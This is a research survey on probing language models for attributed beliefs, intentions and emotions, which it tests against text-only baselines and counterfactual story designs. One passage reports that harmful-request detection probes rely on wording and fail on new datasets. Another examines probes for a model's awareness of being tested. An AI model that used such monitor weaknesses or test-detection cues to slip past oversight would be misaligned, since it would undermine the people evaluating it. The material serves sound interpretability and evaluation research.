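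The messages that only imply an intention come closer to what most people mean by reading someone's mind. They also introduce a new cue, because a birthday present is a warmer subject than a portfolio. Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for both intentions, trained the probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. A probe that detected only warmth would have scored about 50%. The probe scored 83% for Qwen2.5-3B and 63% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the reverse transfer gave 75% to 80%. Warmth is therefore not the whole explanation, although 63% is modest and hard to judge because the study does not give a word-count score for the same transfer. Birthday presents and portfolios also differ in that one belongs to private life and the other to work.

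In a final test, a probe trained on the templates correctly classified all 23 messages that Kwon wrote freely, such as one from someone six months sober who wants to tell somebody. Kwon also labeled the messages and calls this a smoke test.

### Emotion

Most of a recent emotion probe's score can be obtained from the words alone. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, used 4,000 short descriptions of situations from a crowdsourced collection, 400 for each of ten emotions. They averaged the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over each description and trained a probe on every layer. They chose layer 11 by cross-validation on four fifths of the descriptions, then tested its probe once on the remaining fifth.

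| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Best probe | 63.6% |

The control with shuffled labels would give the best probe a selectivity of 53 points, but the probe beats TF-IDF by 9 points. TF-IDF, which uses only word counts, achieves 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing, since (54.6 − 10)/(63.6 − 10) ≈ 0.83. This is unsurprising because some descriptions name the feeling. The printed example for "afraid" says the writer was scared, and the one for "grateful" says "thankful".

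The remaining 9 points are probably real, since they amount to more than three standard errors on 800 test descriptions. The embedding layer contains the word similarities that the language model learned in training, such as that between "scared" and "frightened", yet it does no better than TF-IDF. The later layers' advantage therefore probably comes from words in combination rather than from similarities between individual words.

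The advantage also varies between emotions. Bollepally and colleagues trained separate classifiers for pairs of emotions. The probe distinguished "furious" from "grateful" 98.0% of the time, 10.5 points more than TF-IDF. For "afraid" and "terrified", which differ mainly in how strong the person's fear is, the probe scored 60.3% and TF-IDF 61.4%, so the activations gave no advantage over word counts.

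A probe's average margin over a text-only baseline combines texts whose wording reveals the answer with texts whose wording doesn't. *Structured but Silent* (2026) separates them for probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes on Llama-3.1-8B got all three labels right 60.5% of the time, while baselines using word counts, n-grams and sentence embeddings scored between 35.9% and 38.6%. A similar test for emotion would use descriptions like "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday," which the crowdworkers wrote for "furious."

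### Other probes for what people want

Text-only baselines are not yet routine in research on the goals that models attribute to people. Majumdar and colleagues probed for a character's intentions in a grid world, and relied on shuffled labels and on retraining the probes with a single suspicious clause. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) looked for the beliefs, desires and intentions of people negotiating or persuading each other. The paper's main text compares each model's layers with one another but not with a text-only classifier.

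Their main method used a second copy of the model instead of a linear probe. They inserted activations from a model that had processed a dialogue into this copy and asked it about the speakers' mental states. Answers were most accurate with activations from the early layers, and they concluded that models represent mental states mainly there. But the second copy is a complete language model, so it could work out the answer itself from activations that still closely resemble the words of the dialogue.

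The scores fit this explanation. Layer 0, the lowest layer tested, can serve as a rough substitute for an embedding-layer baseline. On the persuasion dialogues, no later layer beat layer 0 by more than 3.4 points in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, speaker and type of mental state. The exception was the persuader's desire in Llama-3-8B, where accuracy rose from 42.3% at layer 0 to 52.8% at layer 4.

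Developers have a practical interest in detecting the intention to do harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, re-examined probes that separate malicious requests from harmless ones. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on requests from the same sources as their training data. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats every word or short phrase as independent evidence, scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. These scores suggested that the probes might also be relying on wording. Consistent with this, the same kind of probe recognised fewer than half of the requests in two other collections of harmful requests.

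A model's own goals are easier to check than the goals it attributes to people. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) decoded which step of a programming task a model would carry out next, and could compare the result with the code it went on to write. When the goal belongs to a person who shares a birdhouse in an invented message, researchers can compare the decoded goal only with the label they assigned.

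### Where word counts must fail

A word-count classifier fails on BigToM's protagonist label for a different reason than on Kwon's messages. In Kwon's test, the held-out phrasings share few useful words with the training data. In BigToM, the classifier can detect whether the character sees the change and whether the statement names the new state, but the label is the product of these two cues, which a linear classifier can't compute.

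A belief probe would therefore outperform word counts here even if the activations contained only a mixture of the two cues. N-grams don't help, because the cues are in different sentences. Averaged embeddings don't help either, because a linear classifier on them is still a weighted word count. Conditional probing has the same weakness, because if *B* consists of word counts and the probes are linear, *B* predicts nothing about the label and the method attributes all predictive performance to the activations.

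A fairer baseline would also multiply the cues, like the pair of cue probes suggested earlier, but would use text instead of activations. One classifier could check whether the story's last sentence contains a negation, and another could judge from the statement's wording whether it names the new state. The first would make no mistakes on the stories that Zhu and colleagues print, so the product of the two answers would be right exactly as often as the second classifier.

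The second classifier could score about 15 points below what a person could achieve just by judging how bad the statements sound, and still match the best attention head in Mistral-7B. An untrained model would also be a useful baseline, because even layers with random weights can multiply their inputs together.

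## Building counterfactual stories that separate belief from its cues

A text-only baseline can reveal that a dataset's wording predicts its labels, but it doesn't fix the dataset. Researchers who write their own stories can prevent the problem by writing several versions of each one, so that the belief changes while a cue stays the same, and vice versa. The procedure has five steps.

1. Name the belief variable. For Ravi's keys, it is whether Ravi knows that Lena has moved them.
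2. List the cues that could stand in for it, such as a negation, the place mentioned last, the verb, and the place that the statement names.
3. Cross the cues, so that each one occurs equally often with both labels and with every combination of the others.
4. Keep all versions of a scenario on the same side of the train-test split.
5. Check that no single cue, and no simple pair of cues, predicts the label.

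BigToM's templates combine each version of what the character sees with each version of what the statement names, but they keep the order of mention fixed. The passages about Sean and Anna also vary the order and the verb.

### One story in 32 versions

In every version of this example, Ravi leaves his keys in a drawer and Lena moves them to a shelf. Four things vary:

- **The ending.** Ravi sees the move, does not see it, is asleep in the next room, or does not see it but hears about it when Lena tells him. He ends up aware of the move in two of these endings, and the word "not" appears in one aware and one unaware ending.
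- **The order of mention.** Lena either takes the keys out of the drawer and puts them on the shelf, or puts them on the shelf after taking them out of the drawer.
- **The verb.** The statement begins "Ravi thinks the keys are" or "Ravi will look for the keys".
- **The queried location.** The statement names the drawer or the shelf.

This makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 versions. The statement is true of Ravi if he is aware and it names the shelf, or if he is unaware and it names the drawer. The table gives the accuracy of several rules that use only cues, first with just the "sees" and "does not see" endings and then with all four endings.

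| Rule for calling the statement true | Two endings | Four endings |
|---|---|---|
| The verb is "thinks" | 50% | 50% |
| The ending contains "not" | 50% | 50% |
| The statement names the drawer | 50% | 50% |
| The statement names the place mentioned last | 50% | 50% |
| It names the drawer after "not", or the shelf otherwise | 100% | 50% |
| It names the drawer after "not" or "asleep", or the shelf otherwise | 100% | 75% |
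| The same, but with the shelf after "tells" | 100% | 100% |

The 50% scores follow from the crossing. Each combination of ending, order and verb appears in two stories, one for each location, and the two stories have opposite labels. A rule that doesn't use the location gives both stories the same answer, so it gets exactly one right, however it combines the other features. The same argument applies to any rule that doesn't use the ending.

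With two endings, crossing order, verb and location still leaves a perfect shortcut, because "not" always means that Ravi is unaware. The other two endings break that link, but a rule based on a short list of words still classifies every story correctly. Crossing more cues would not change this.

Some cues can't be varied independently of whether a belief is true. If the keys are on the shelf, "Ravi thinks the keys are in the drawer" can be true, but "Ravi knows the keys are in the drawer" can't, because "know" is factive. Location names are easier to balance. The keys should move from the shelf to the drawer in half of the scenarios and from the drawer to the shelf in the other half, so that neither word is tied to the old location.

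As with Kwon's 16 phrasings, the number of scenarios can matter more than the number of texts. If accuracy is 80% on 3,200 texts drawn from 100 scenarios, the standard error could be as high as 4 percentage points, rather than the 0.7 expected if the texts were independent.

In ordinary false-belief stories, the correct answer depends on whether the character's belief is false. In the Sally story, the answer is the old location if her belief is false and the new one if it is true, so a component that responds to the falsehood of the belief is hard to distinguish from one that carries the answer. Sahin and colleagues varied the two independently by exchanging the locations. A book might move from the desk to the shelf unseen in one story, and from the shelf to the desk in full view in the other, so that "desk" is the right answer both times. Other pairs of stories changed the answer but not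 whether the belief was false, or changed both. Changing the answer and changing whether the belief was false depended on largely different attention heads.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Comparing the versions of a story in pairs gives two tests. In a sensitivity test, the edit changes the belief, so the decoded label should flip. In an invariance test, the edit changes the words but not the belief, so the label should stay the same.

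A probe that detects only the phrase "does not see" fails both the sensitivity test and the invariance test. Its output stays the same when Lena also tells Ravi about the move, even though this changes his belief. Its output flips when "is asleep" replaces the phrase, even though his belief is the same. Both tests are needed because either one alone is easy to pass. A probe that always outputs "true" passes every invariance test, and one that changes its output whenever the text changes passes every sensitivity test.

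Steele and colleagues ran both tests on language models' answers. In their stories about painted cups, they changed "Carol sees Anna but not Ben" to "Carol sees Ben but not Anna". This should change Carol's belief about the colour, and the model's answer changed in 99% of 200 cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 99.5% for Mistral-7B.

The invariance test used stories that state the belief outright, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue". Adding a clause about what she could see should not change the answer, and it didn't in any case for either Qwen model or in 95% of cases for Mistral-7B. The models' answers thus depended on visibility when it was needed to infer the belief and hardly at all when it wasn't. A rule that always gives the colour used by whoever is named after "sees" would pass the first test but fail the second.

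In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the story first stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then had someone repaint the object. The model gave the new colour 91% of the time when the character saw the repainting, and kept the stated colour 84% of the time when she didn't. Both stories mention the new colour last, so naming the last colour can't explain the difference. When the story restated the original belief after a repainting that the character had seen, the model always gave the stated colour, so events the character saw didn't simply override everything else.

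These results concern answers, but the same edits would work on a probe. The researcher would train the probe on other scenarios, keep it fixed, and put the same statement, such as "The cup is blue", after the original and edited stories. Both activations then come from the same final word. If they are *h* and *h*′, the edit changes the probe's total by

Δ = (w · h′ + b) − (w · h + b) = w · (h′ − h).

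Swapping Anna and Ben should produce a Δ large enough to move the total across zero in the right direction, while adding the clause to a stated belief should produce a Δ close to zero. Because Δ is continuous, it can also show when an irrelevant edit moves the probe halfway to the wrong label without changing its output.

Counting the sensitivity pairs in which both outputs are correct is a better measure than counting flips, because a probe that gets both versions wrong also flips. If a probe is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it flips in 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²) but gets both versions right in only 64%. A probe that guesses at random flips in 50% of pairs and gets both right in 25%.

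### How altered stories entered the debate

Tests of this kind became prominent in 2023, after Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered Kosinski's stories in small ways that should have changed the characters' beliefs.

In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it and reads the label, so she should believe it contains chocolate. When GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about her belief, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Ullman then made the bag transparent and removed the remark that Sam couldn't see inside. Now she should believe it contains popcorn, but the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" about 0%.

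The model failed the sensitivity test on the first question but passed it on a second, which asked it to complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. After the edit, the probability of "chocolate" fell from 82% to 36%, and "popcorn" became the more likely answer at 58%.

Ullman initially reported that the model failed both questions, but the prompt he used then contained an accidental double space before one sentence. With that extra space, "chocolate" was the top answer to the second question too, at 53%. An extra space can't change what Sam believes, so the typo served as an invariance test, which the model failed.

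Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned Ullman's examples into a dataset of 183 items. Kosinski's stories all involved false beliefs, so the researchers added true-belief versions to the set about mislabelled containers. They also wrote up to four altered versions of each story. In the stories about an object that changes place, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the original false-belief items correctly. It got none right when the containers were transparent, or when the object was on top of the containers instead of inside them. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two variants, respectively.

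Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics. GPT-4 did more than always name the old place, because it also got 83.3% right when someone told the character about the move, which makes the old place the wrong answer. Always naming the old place would give 100% on the originals and 0% on both altered versions. GPT-4 evidently took account of what characters were told, but not of what they could see for themselves.

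To find out which inference language models were missing, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, added one phrase at a time to stories about transparent containers with misleading labels.

| Change to the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None: the container is "transparent" | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 20% |
| She also looks at the container | 40% |
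| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what it says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |

The last two rows are controls. The version about recognising what is written on the container is as long as the successful one and also puts an extra sentence between the label and the question, so distance from the label explains little of the improvement. The version about visualising also mentions the character's mind, which helps, but not enough. Pi and colleagues also swapped the contents and the labels across stories, in case some items went better with some containers. They concluded that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it.

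A model that fails an altered story may still be able to keep track of beliefs. Likewise, if a probe fails on stories with transparent boxes, it may be relying on a phrase like "does not see", or the model may never have worked out that the character could see the contents. However, the phrase that raised GPT-4's accuracy to 90% comes close to stating the answer, so a simple rule about the word "recognises" would also succeed.

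Later models pass most of these tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reports results for new stories based on Ullman's edits, written so that the models could not have seen them in training. The 2025 versions of GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini earned full marks when someone told the character about the move, and nearly full marks on transparent containers with misleading labels. But when an object changed place in plain view, GPT-5 earned only half marks with transparent containers and the others earned none, and no model earned any with objects on top of containers.

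The paper suggests that these two edits are hard because they require picturing the scene. The expected answers may also be less certain than they look. Someone who comes home to fetch a flower might walk straight to where she left it, unless the story has her look around the room first, as in Ullman's version with the object on top.

### Automated construction

Writing altered stories by hand is slow, and random generation mostly produces stories in which nobody is mistaken. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 random stories in which people enter and leave rooms and move objects. In 78% to 87% of them, depending on the number of people and moves, every question about beliefs had the same answer no matter which person it was about.

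ExploreToM is a program that constructs stories from actions, using exact rules for how each action changes the world and the characters' beliefs about it. When Beth salts an apple, for example, the program records that everyone in the room knows this and knows that the others know. Modifiers can make the characters' beliefs differ by adding a secret witness or having someone get distracted by a phone without the others noticing. The program then derives the questions and answers from its records, so no language model has to judge what a character believes.

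To find difficult stories, ExploreToM uses A* search, which repeatedly extends the most promising unfinished story. It ranks a story *s* by

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where a lower value is better. Here *g*(*s*) is the accuracy of the model under test on questions about the story so far, and *h*(*s*) is a small penalty if random continuations seldom meet the user's requirements, such as a certain number of people. The search thus moves towards stories that the model gets wrong.

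Sclar and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two open-weight models in December 2024. The first two columns of figures below give the lowest and highest accuracy for any set of permitted actions, on questions about what one character believes. The third comes from a random sample that also included questions about beliefs about beliefs.

| Model | Hardest set of actions | Easiest set of actions | Random sample |
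|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 77% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 75% | 57% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 53% | 30% |

The often-quoted 9% and 0% are therefore the lowest scores among 18 sets of stories, all of which the program had selected because the same model got them wrong. GPT-4o scored 68% and 74% on samples selected for the other two models' errors. Many of the errors also had little to do with differences between people's beliefs. GPT-4o scored 37% on questions that every character would answer the same way, and 58% on the rest. Often the model had apparently lost track of the objects, and so of what anyone would believe about them.

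Newer models do much better on simpler stories. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated the probability that a character would look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned nearly 100% probability to the container that matched the character's belief, whether it used low, medium or high reasoning effort. GPT-4o assigned that container only 43% in one condition.

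Success on the classic plot may not carry over to other plots. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) describes a program that generates either the exact sequence of events in the Sally story or a random sequence of the same length. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 were always right about the Sally sequence but much less accurate on the random ones. *OSCToM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to generate difficult stories about nested beliefs.

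ExploreToM is most useful for probing because it records beliefs, which gives a label for every character at every point in the story. Its search is less useful because stories that are hard for a model can still contain shortcuts, such as the link in ExploreToM between the most prominent room and the right answer. A researcher could adapt the search by having *g*(*s*) measure the accuracy of a set of cue-only rules instead of the model's. The search would then favour stories in which the cues point to the wrong belief, but the crossing would still have to balance the labels.

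### The cue that can't be removed

However carefully researchers cross the cues, a story has to include information about what a character could know. Two stories in which the character's beliefs differ must therefore differ somewhere in their wording. Researchers can vary that difference but can't remove it, and a probe could rely on it.

They can at least make it hard to exploit by having characters learn things in many ways. In the four pairs below, Maya is a second character, and both versions in each pair contain exactly the same words.

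| How Ravi could find out | Ravi is unaware | Ravi is aware |
|---|---|---|
| Being there | Ravi is in the garden and Maya is with Lena. | Maya is in the garden and Ravi is with Lena. |
| Being awake | Ravi is asleep and Maya is watching Lena. | Maya is asleep and Ravi is watching Lena. |
| Seeing into a box | Lena puts the keys in the tin box and the stamps in the glass one. | Lena puts the stamps in the tin box and the keys in the glass one. |
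| A phone call | Lena phones Maya about moving the keys and Ravi about dinner. | Lena phones Ravi about moving the keys and Maya about dinner. |

In the third pair, Ravi comes back and looks at both boxes. In the fourth, he and Maya are both out. Like the swap of Anna and Ben, these pairs ensure that no single word predicts whether Ravi knows about the move, since "asleep" and "garden" appear in both cases. A probe has to combine the word with the right person. The order of the names also needs to vary independently of Ravi's knowledge, because in the first two pairs he is unaware of the move exactly when the story names him first.

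A list of phrases such as "Ravi is asleep" and "Ravi is in the garden" would still predict his awareness perfectly. If a rule covers a fraction *k* of the ways in which the stories convey awareness and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2.

A rule that covers one of the four pairs would score 62.5%, and one that covers all four would score 100%. A probe trained on varied stories may just learn a longer list of cues, so some of the ways characters find things out must appear only in the test.

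Researchers should also report results for each kind of story separately. An average of 85% could mean that a probe is right 85% of the time on all four kinds, or that it is perfect on three and scores 40% on stories with phone calls. In the second case, the probe may have learned to track what a character has seen rather than what the character knows.

### Errors and unnatural text

Each extra version of a story adds a chance of mislabeling. A human reader agreed with the program's answers to 99 of 100 questions about ExploreToM's bare plots. After a language model rewrote the plots as natural-sounding stories, agreement fell to 89 of another 100 questions. If all the disagreements came from wrong labels, a probe that decoded every belief correctly would score only 89%.

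Sclar and colleagues found that the rewriting also raised the models' accuracy by 12 points, an effect that matters more for probes. They found that this was partly because the rewritten text sometimes made the characters' mental states more explicit. A plot might say only that Anne left the room, and the finished story might add that she had no idea what happened next. If such remarks appear mostly in stories about unaware characters, the rewriting restores a cue that the crossing had removed. Any text-only baseline should therefore use the finished stories, not the plots.

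Even careful human writers add hints without meaning to. Hu and colleagues discuss a story by Shapira and colleagues about a hard drive of audio files that is "confusingly" labeled as containing video. The boss tells an engineer to ignore the label, so she should believe him, but the word "confusingly" may lead a reader to expect a confused character. Their other example is a story that mentions that Sam can't smell or taste the contents of a transparent bag. Both details are true but so odd to mention that a reader may suspect Sam has to rely on the label after all.

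Editing one sentence can also leave another out of date. In one of Ullman's stories, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat from the basket to the box, and John believes him. The story keeps its original ending, which says that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. GPT-3.5 gave a 97% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. This answer was wrong, but the leftover sentence partly supported it.

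Odd wording does less harm if it is equally common with both labels. A strange detail that appears in both stories of a pair can't distinguish them, though it may still make them harder to follow. Tests with human readers can measure this effect. In the study of random event sequences, twelve students averaged 96% on 50 stories each, so unclear text is unlikely to explain the models' difficulties there.

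If readers disagree with the label of one version, the researcher should fix that version or drop the whole scenario. Dropping only that version would upset the balance between cues and labels. Readers are most likely to disagree about subtle cases, such as the glass box, and removing those would leave a dataset in which "sees" and "does not see" predict the label again.

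## Testing a probe on new wordings, templates and datasets

A probe may depend on cues that researchers overlooked, however carefully they balanced its training data. Researchers can check this by testing the probe, without retraining it, on texts that differ from that data. The strength of the evidence from a successful test depends on how the texts differ, and published belief probes have mostly passed only the easiest version.

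### From new stories to new ways of finding out

The table uses the example of a probe trained on stories in which Ravi "sees" or "does not see" Lena move his keys. It lists five changes, ordered roughly from the least demanding test to the most.

| What changes | Example of a test story | Cues that can still predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| The people and objects | Maya does not see Tom move her passport. | Every cue in the template, including "does not see" |
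| The wording | Lena moves the keys without Ravi noticing. | Phrases with a similar meaning, the plot and the order of mention |
| The template | The keys are on the shelf. Lena put them there after finding them in the drawer, while Ravi was asleep. | Habits of the dataset's writers, such as making each new state worse than the old one |
| The dataset | Another group's stories about people who enter and leave rooms | Anything the two datasets happen to share |
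| The way the character finds out | Ravi misses the move, but Lena phones to tell him. | Cues common to every way of finding out |

This order is only rough, because two groups can independently build datasets that use the same plot, while a single researcher can write a new template that removes the main cue. *Think Twice* (2023), for instance, describes both ToMi and BigToM as variations on the Sally and Anne story. Changing the setting can also leave the plot intact. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 move OpenToM's stories to a hospital, a museum and an airport to test whether trained models could handle unfamiliar settings. The rewrites preserved the logic of who believes what, so a probe that relied on the plot could still do so.

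The usual held-out accuracy on BigToM covers only new people and objects. The same is true of the grid-world probes trained by Majumdar and colleagues, who split 444 scenarios in half, using one half to train and rank the probes and the other for the tests that depended on them. This split prevents the choice of probes from inflating the later results, but a single program generated all the scenarios, so any regularity in its output appears in both halves. Kwon tested new wordings by holding out phrasings, but for intentions rather than beliefs.

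### The same probe or a new one

Transfer accuracy is the share of new examples that an already trained probe classifies correctly with its weights *w* and constant *b* unchanged. Researchers sometimes report that a probing result generalises to a second dataset after training new probes on it. This is a replication and does not measure transfer, because training fits the new probes' weights and constants to the new labels.

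Suppose a second dataset says that Ravi is "asleep" or "awake" when Lena moves the keys, and never mentions seeing. A new probe trained on this dataset can score 100% by detecting "asleep", just as the old one scored 100% by detecting "does not see". But the old probe would score about 50% on the second dataset, which would show that it relied on "does not see".

Researchers can reasonably adjust one part of the old probe, its threshold. A new format may shift all the activations so that *w · h* changes by the same amount for every text. The old threshold then puts too many examples on one side, even though the true and false examples are as far apart as before. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes such a case. The researchers trained a probe on plain text to predict whether a statement is true, then applied it to held-out statements in a chat format. The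 threshold was off, but the direction still separated true statements from false ones, so they compared differences in the probe's output instead of its absolute values. Reporting the AUC as well as accuracy would help with belief probes too, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Four changes to the BigToM prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues changed the wording of their BigToM prompts in four ways, none of which alters what Noor believes at the end of the story.

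| Variation | What they added | Accuracy on the protagonist label |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten random tokens before the statement | Generally lower |
| Misleading | A statement from another story, such as "The water valve is closed" | Lower in every model |
| Time specification | "In the end" at the start of the statement | Generally lower |
| Initial belief | A sentence before the swap saying that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk | Higher |

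They had expected the time specification to help, since a statement can be true at the start of a story and false at the end. Accuracy on the oracle label stayed high throughout, at about 95% even with misleading prompts. They concluded that the models represent the all-seeing view robustly but that their representations of other people's beliefs are "brittle".

The paper does not specify whether it reused the original probes for each prompt variation, so the meaning of "brittle" is unclear. If it did, the lower scores show that a direction learned from one prompt works less well on others. If it trained new probes for each variation, the scores show that some prompts make the label harder to extract, but they are not evidence about transfer.

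The misleading prompt suggests that they trained new probes. In the printed example, the unrelated statement comes last, and the probes use the activation at the final token. The original oracle probe would therefore have received an activation from the end of a sentence about a water valve, while its label concerned the milk. It could hardly have been right 95% of the time, but a new probe could have learned how the final activation reflects the earlier statement.

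The lower protagonist accuracy is also less surprising because the unrelated statement comes last. The sentence about the valve doesn't require information about what Noor thinks of the milk, so the model may not carry that information forward to the last token. Putting the unrelated statement first would be a fairer test.

The improvement from stating the initial belief is also hard to interpret. The added sentence is almost identical to one of the tested statements, "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk." It appears whether or not Noor sees the swap, so it does not reveal the label by itself. But it lets the model match two similar sentences instead of comparing a sentence about a belief with a story about milk. That could make the label easier to decode even if the model does not better represent how Noor's belief changes.

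### Directions reused across BigToM's tasks

Zhu and colleagues also looked at two other BigToM tasks, which use the same stories with small changes. In the forward-action task, the story still says whether Noor sees the swap, but the statement describes what she will do next. In the backward-belief task, the reader infers Noor's belief from what she does at the end of the story, such as reaching for the oat milk in the fridge.

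They trained separate probes for each task. Attention heads that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and the probe directions were very similar across tasks. The tasks share most of their text, so probes that rely on the same passages would be expected to produce these results whether or not they detect a belief.

The researchers reused the forward-belief directions unchanged only to steer the model's answers. They took the direction for statements that are true for the protagonist and false for the oracle and added it to the activations while the model answered questions from the other two tasks. The averages in the last column are calculated from their figures.

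| Model and task | True-belief questions | False-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, forward action | 92% → 90% | 30% → 40% | 61% → 65% |
| Mistral-7B, backward belief | 91% → 73% | 22% → 38% | 56.5% → 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B, forward action | 77% → 75% | 48% → 57% | 62.5% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-7B, backward belief | 64% → 57% | 50% → 57% | 57% → 57% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the directions may represent belief more generally. But on the backward-belief questions, the models lost about as much accuracy on true beliefs as they gained on false ones. A direction that pushed answers towards the object's old state regardless of what Noor knows would have the same effect, since the old state is right in the false-belief stories and wrong in the true-belief stories. The average rose on the forward-action questions, but a push towards the old state can raise it for any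 model that leans too far towards the actual state.

The backward-belief stories would be a good test of the probe. They don't say what Noor saw, so a probe that depends on the phrase "does not see" should fail on them. Scoring the trained forward-belief probe on these stories would take little extra work, but the paper doesn't report that score.

Bortoletto and colleagues obtained larger gains by steering models with average differences between activations for contrasting answers. When steered with vectors from the forward-belief task, Llama-2-13B-chat answered both versions of a backward-belief scenario correctly 87% of the time, up from 31%. Forward-belief vectors also helped on a control task in which nothing happens to the milk, where Llama-2-13B's score rose from 52% to 85%. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from a general improvement in choosing answers. The best layer and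 steering strength also differed between tasks, and even between the true-belief and false-belief versions of one task, so the transfer involved some tuning.

### Two attempts with a second dataset

Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing a belief probe across datasets in their work on ToMi. In their example, Evelyn leaves the cellar, Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope, and the statement is "Look for the belt in the bathtub." The story never says that anyone "does not see" anything, so a BigToM probe that depended on that phrase would fail.

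But they again trained new probes. The heads' accuracies on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.86, which shows that the same parts of the model are informative about both. This could be because some heads gather much more information at the last token than others, in which case the same heads would also do best on many labels unrelated to beliefs. The probes' directions were only moderately similar across the two datasets, and less similar than they were across BigToM's own tasks.

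Steering with the unchanged BigToM direction raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, while a random direction gave 63.3%. This is the best evidence so far that something learned from one dataset of belief stories carries over to another. But accuracy on all questions rose by only 1.9 points, so a push towards answering with the old location could again explain much of the effect.

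*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that process video. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos of a grid world with accompanying text. In a typical video, a white figure moves from a red room to a purple room while a yellow figure is in a green room, with the door either open or closed. If the door is closed, the yellow figure still believes that the white figure is in the red room.

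After probing the models on GridToM, they ran "the same probing experiments" on MMToM-QA, a collection of videos of people looking for household objects. They selected and arranged the examples by hand to get pairs of true and false beliefs. They describe the MMToM-QA experiments as a check on their probing method, and the wording suggests that they trained new probes.

Even a GridToM probe applied unchanged to MMToM-QA would have faced a different contrast. For false beliefs in GridToM, the positive examples showed the world as the yellow figure saw it and the negative examples showed everything, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether part of the video was hidden. MMToM-QA provides positive and negative examples only in text, so it lacks this cue.

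No study appears to have trained a belief probe on one dataset and tested it, unchanged, on another that different researchers built. Nor does any study appear to have tested a probe on stories where characters learn things in a way that was absent from the training stories. Steele and colleagues have suitable stories for the second test, since some state a belief and others leave it to be inferred from what the character saw. But their main evidence comes from the models' answers and from interventions on activations.

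| Study | What changed | Did the researchers keep the trained probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Bortoletto and colleagues | New examples from BigToM's template | Yes |
| Jamali and colleagues | New trials from the same collection | Yes |
| Majumdar and colleagues | New scenarios from the same generator | Yes |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | The wording of the prompt | Not stated, probably not |
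| Zhu and colleagues | Another BigToM task | No, but they reused directions for steering |
| Zhu and colleagues | ToMi instead of BigToM | No, but they reused directions for steering |
| Li and colleagues | MMToM-QA instead of GridToM | Apparently not |

### How much a direction depends on its wording

The most detailed measurement of this comes from probes for whether a model detects that it is being tested. These probes concern the model's own situation rather than another person's beliefs, so the figures may not hold for belief probes, but the same method would work on them.

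Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a common method in which researchers average the activations for prompts that announce a test, do the same for prompts that suggest ordinary use, and subtract one average from the other. They then measure how well the resulting direction separates other texts. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical tasks inside each pair.

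Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The contrast was much the same with activations from the last token, the position that belief probes normally use.

A single task recovered a pair's direction almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.9925. A researcher who kept adding tasks would therefore see a very stable direction and might mistake it for the model's general representation of being tested, even though it would change with the framing. In another group's data, where wording varied between items, a single item recovered the direction poorly, with a similarity of 0.138. BigToM's stories usually end with the same kind of sentence, so Zhu and colleagues' 100 random splits test stability across stories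 but not across wordings.

The framing also affected whether scores rose or fell with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 pairs of framings and negative for 15. Two published studies had reported opposite signs, and Noël could reproduce either result by choosing the framing.

#### Why more wordings help

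Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological measurement, to divide the variance in scores among the model, the wording, the items and their combinations. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance.

The generalizability coefficient measures how reliably the scores would rank the models if someone repeated the study with other wordings and items:

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣₑₛ/(kn)).

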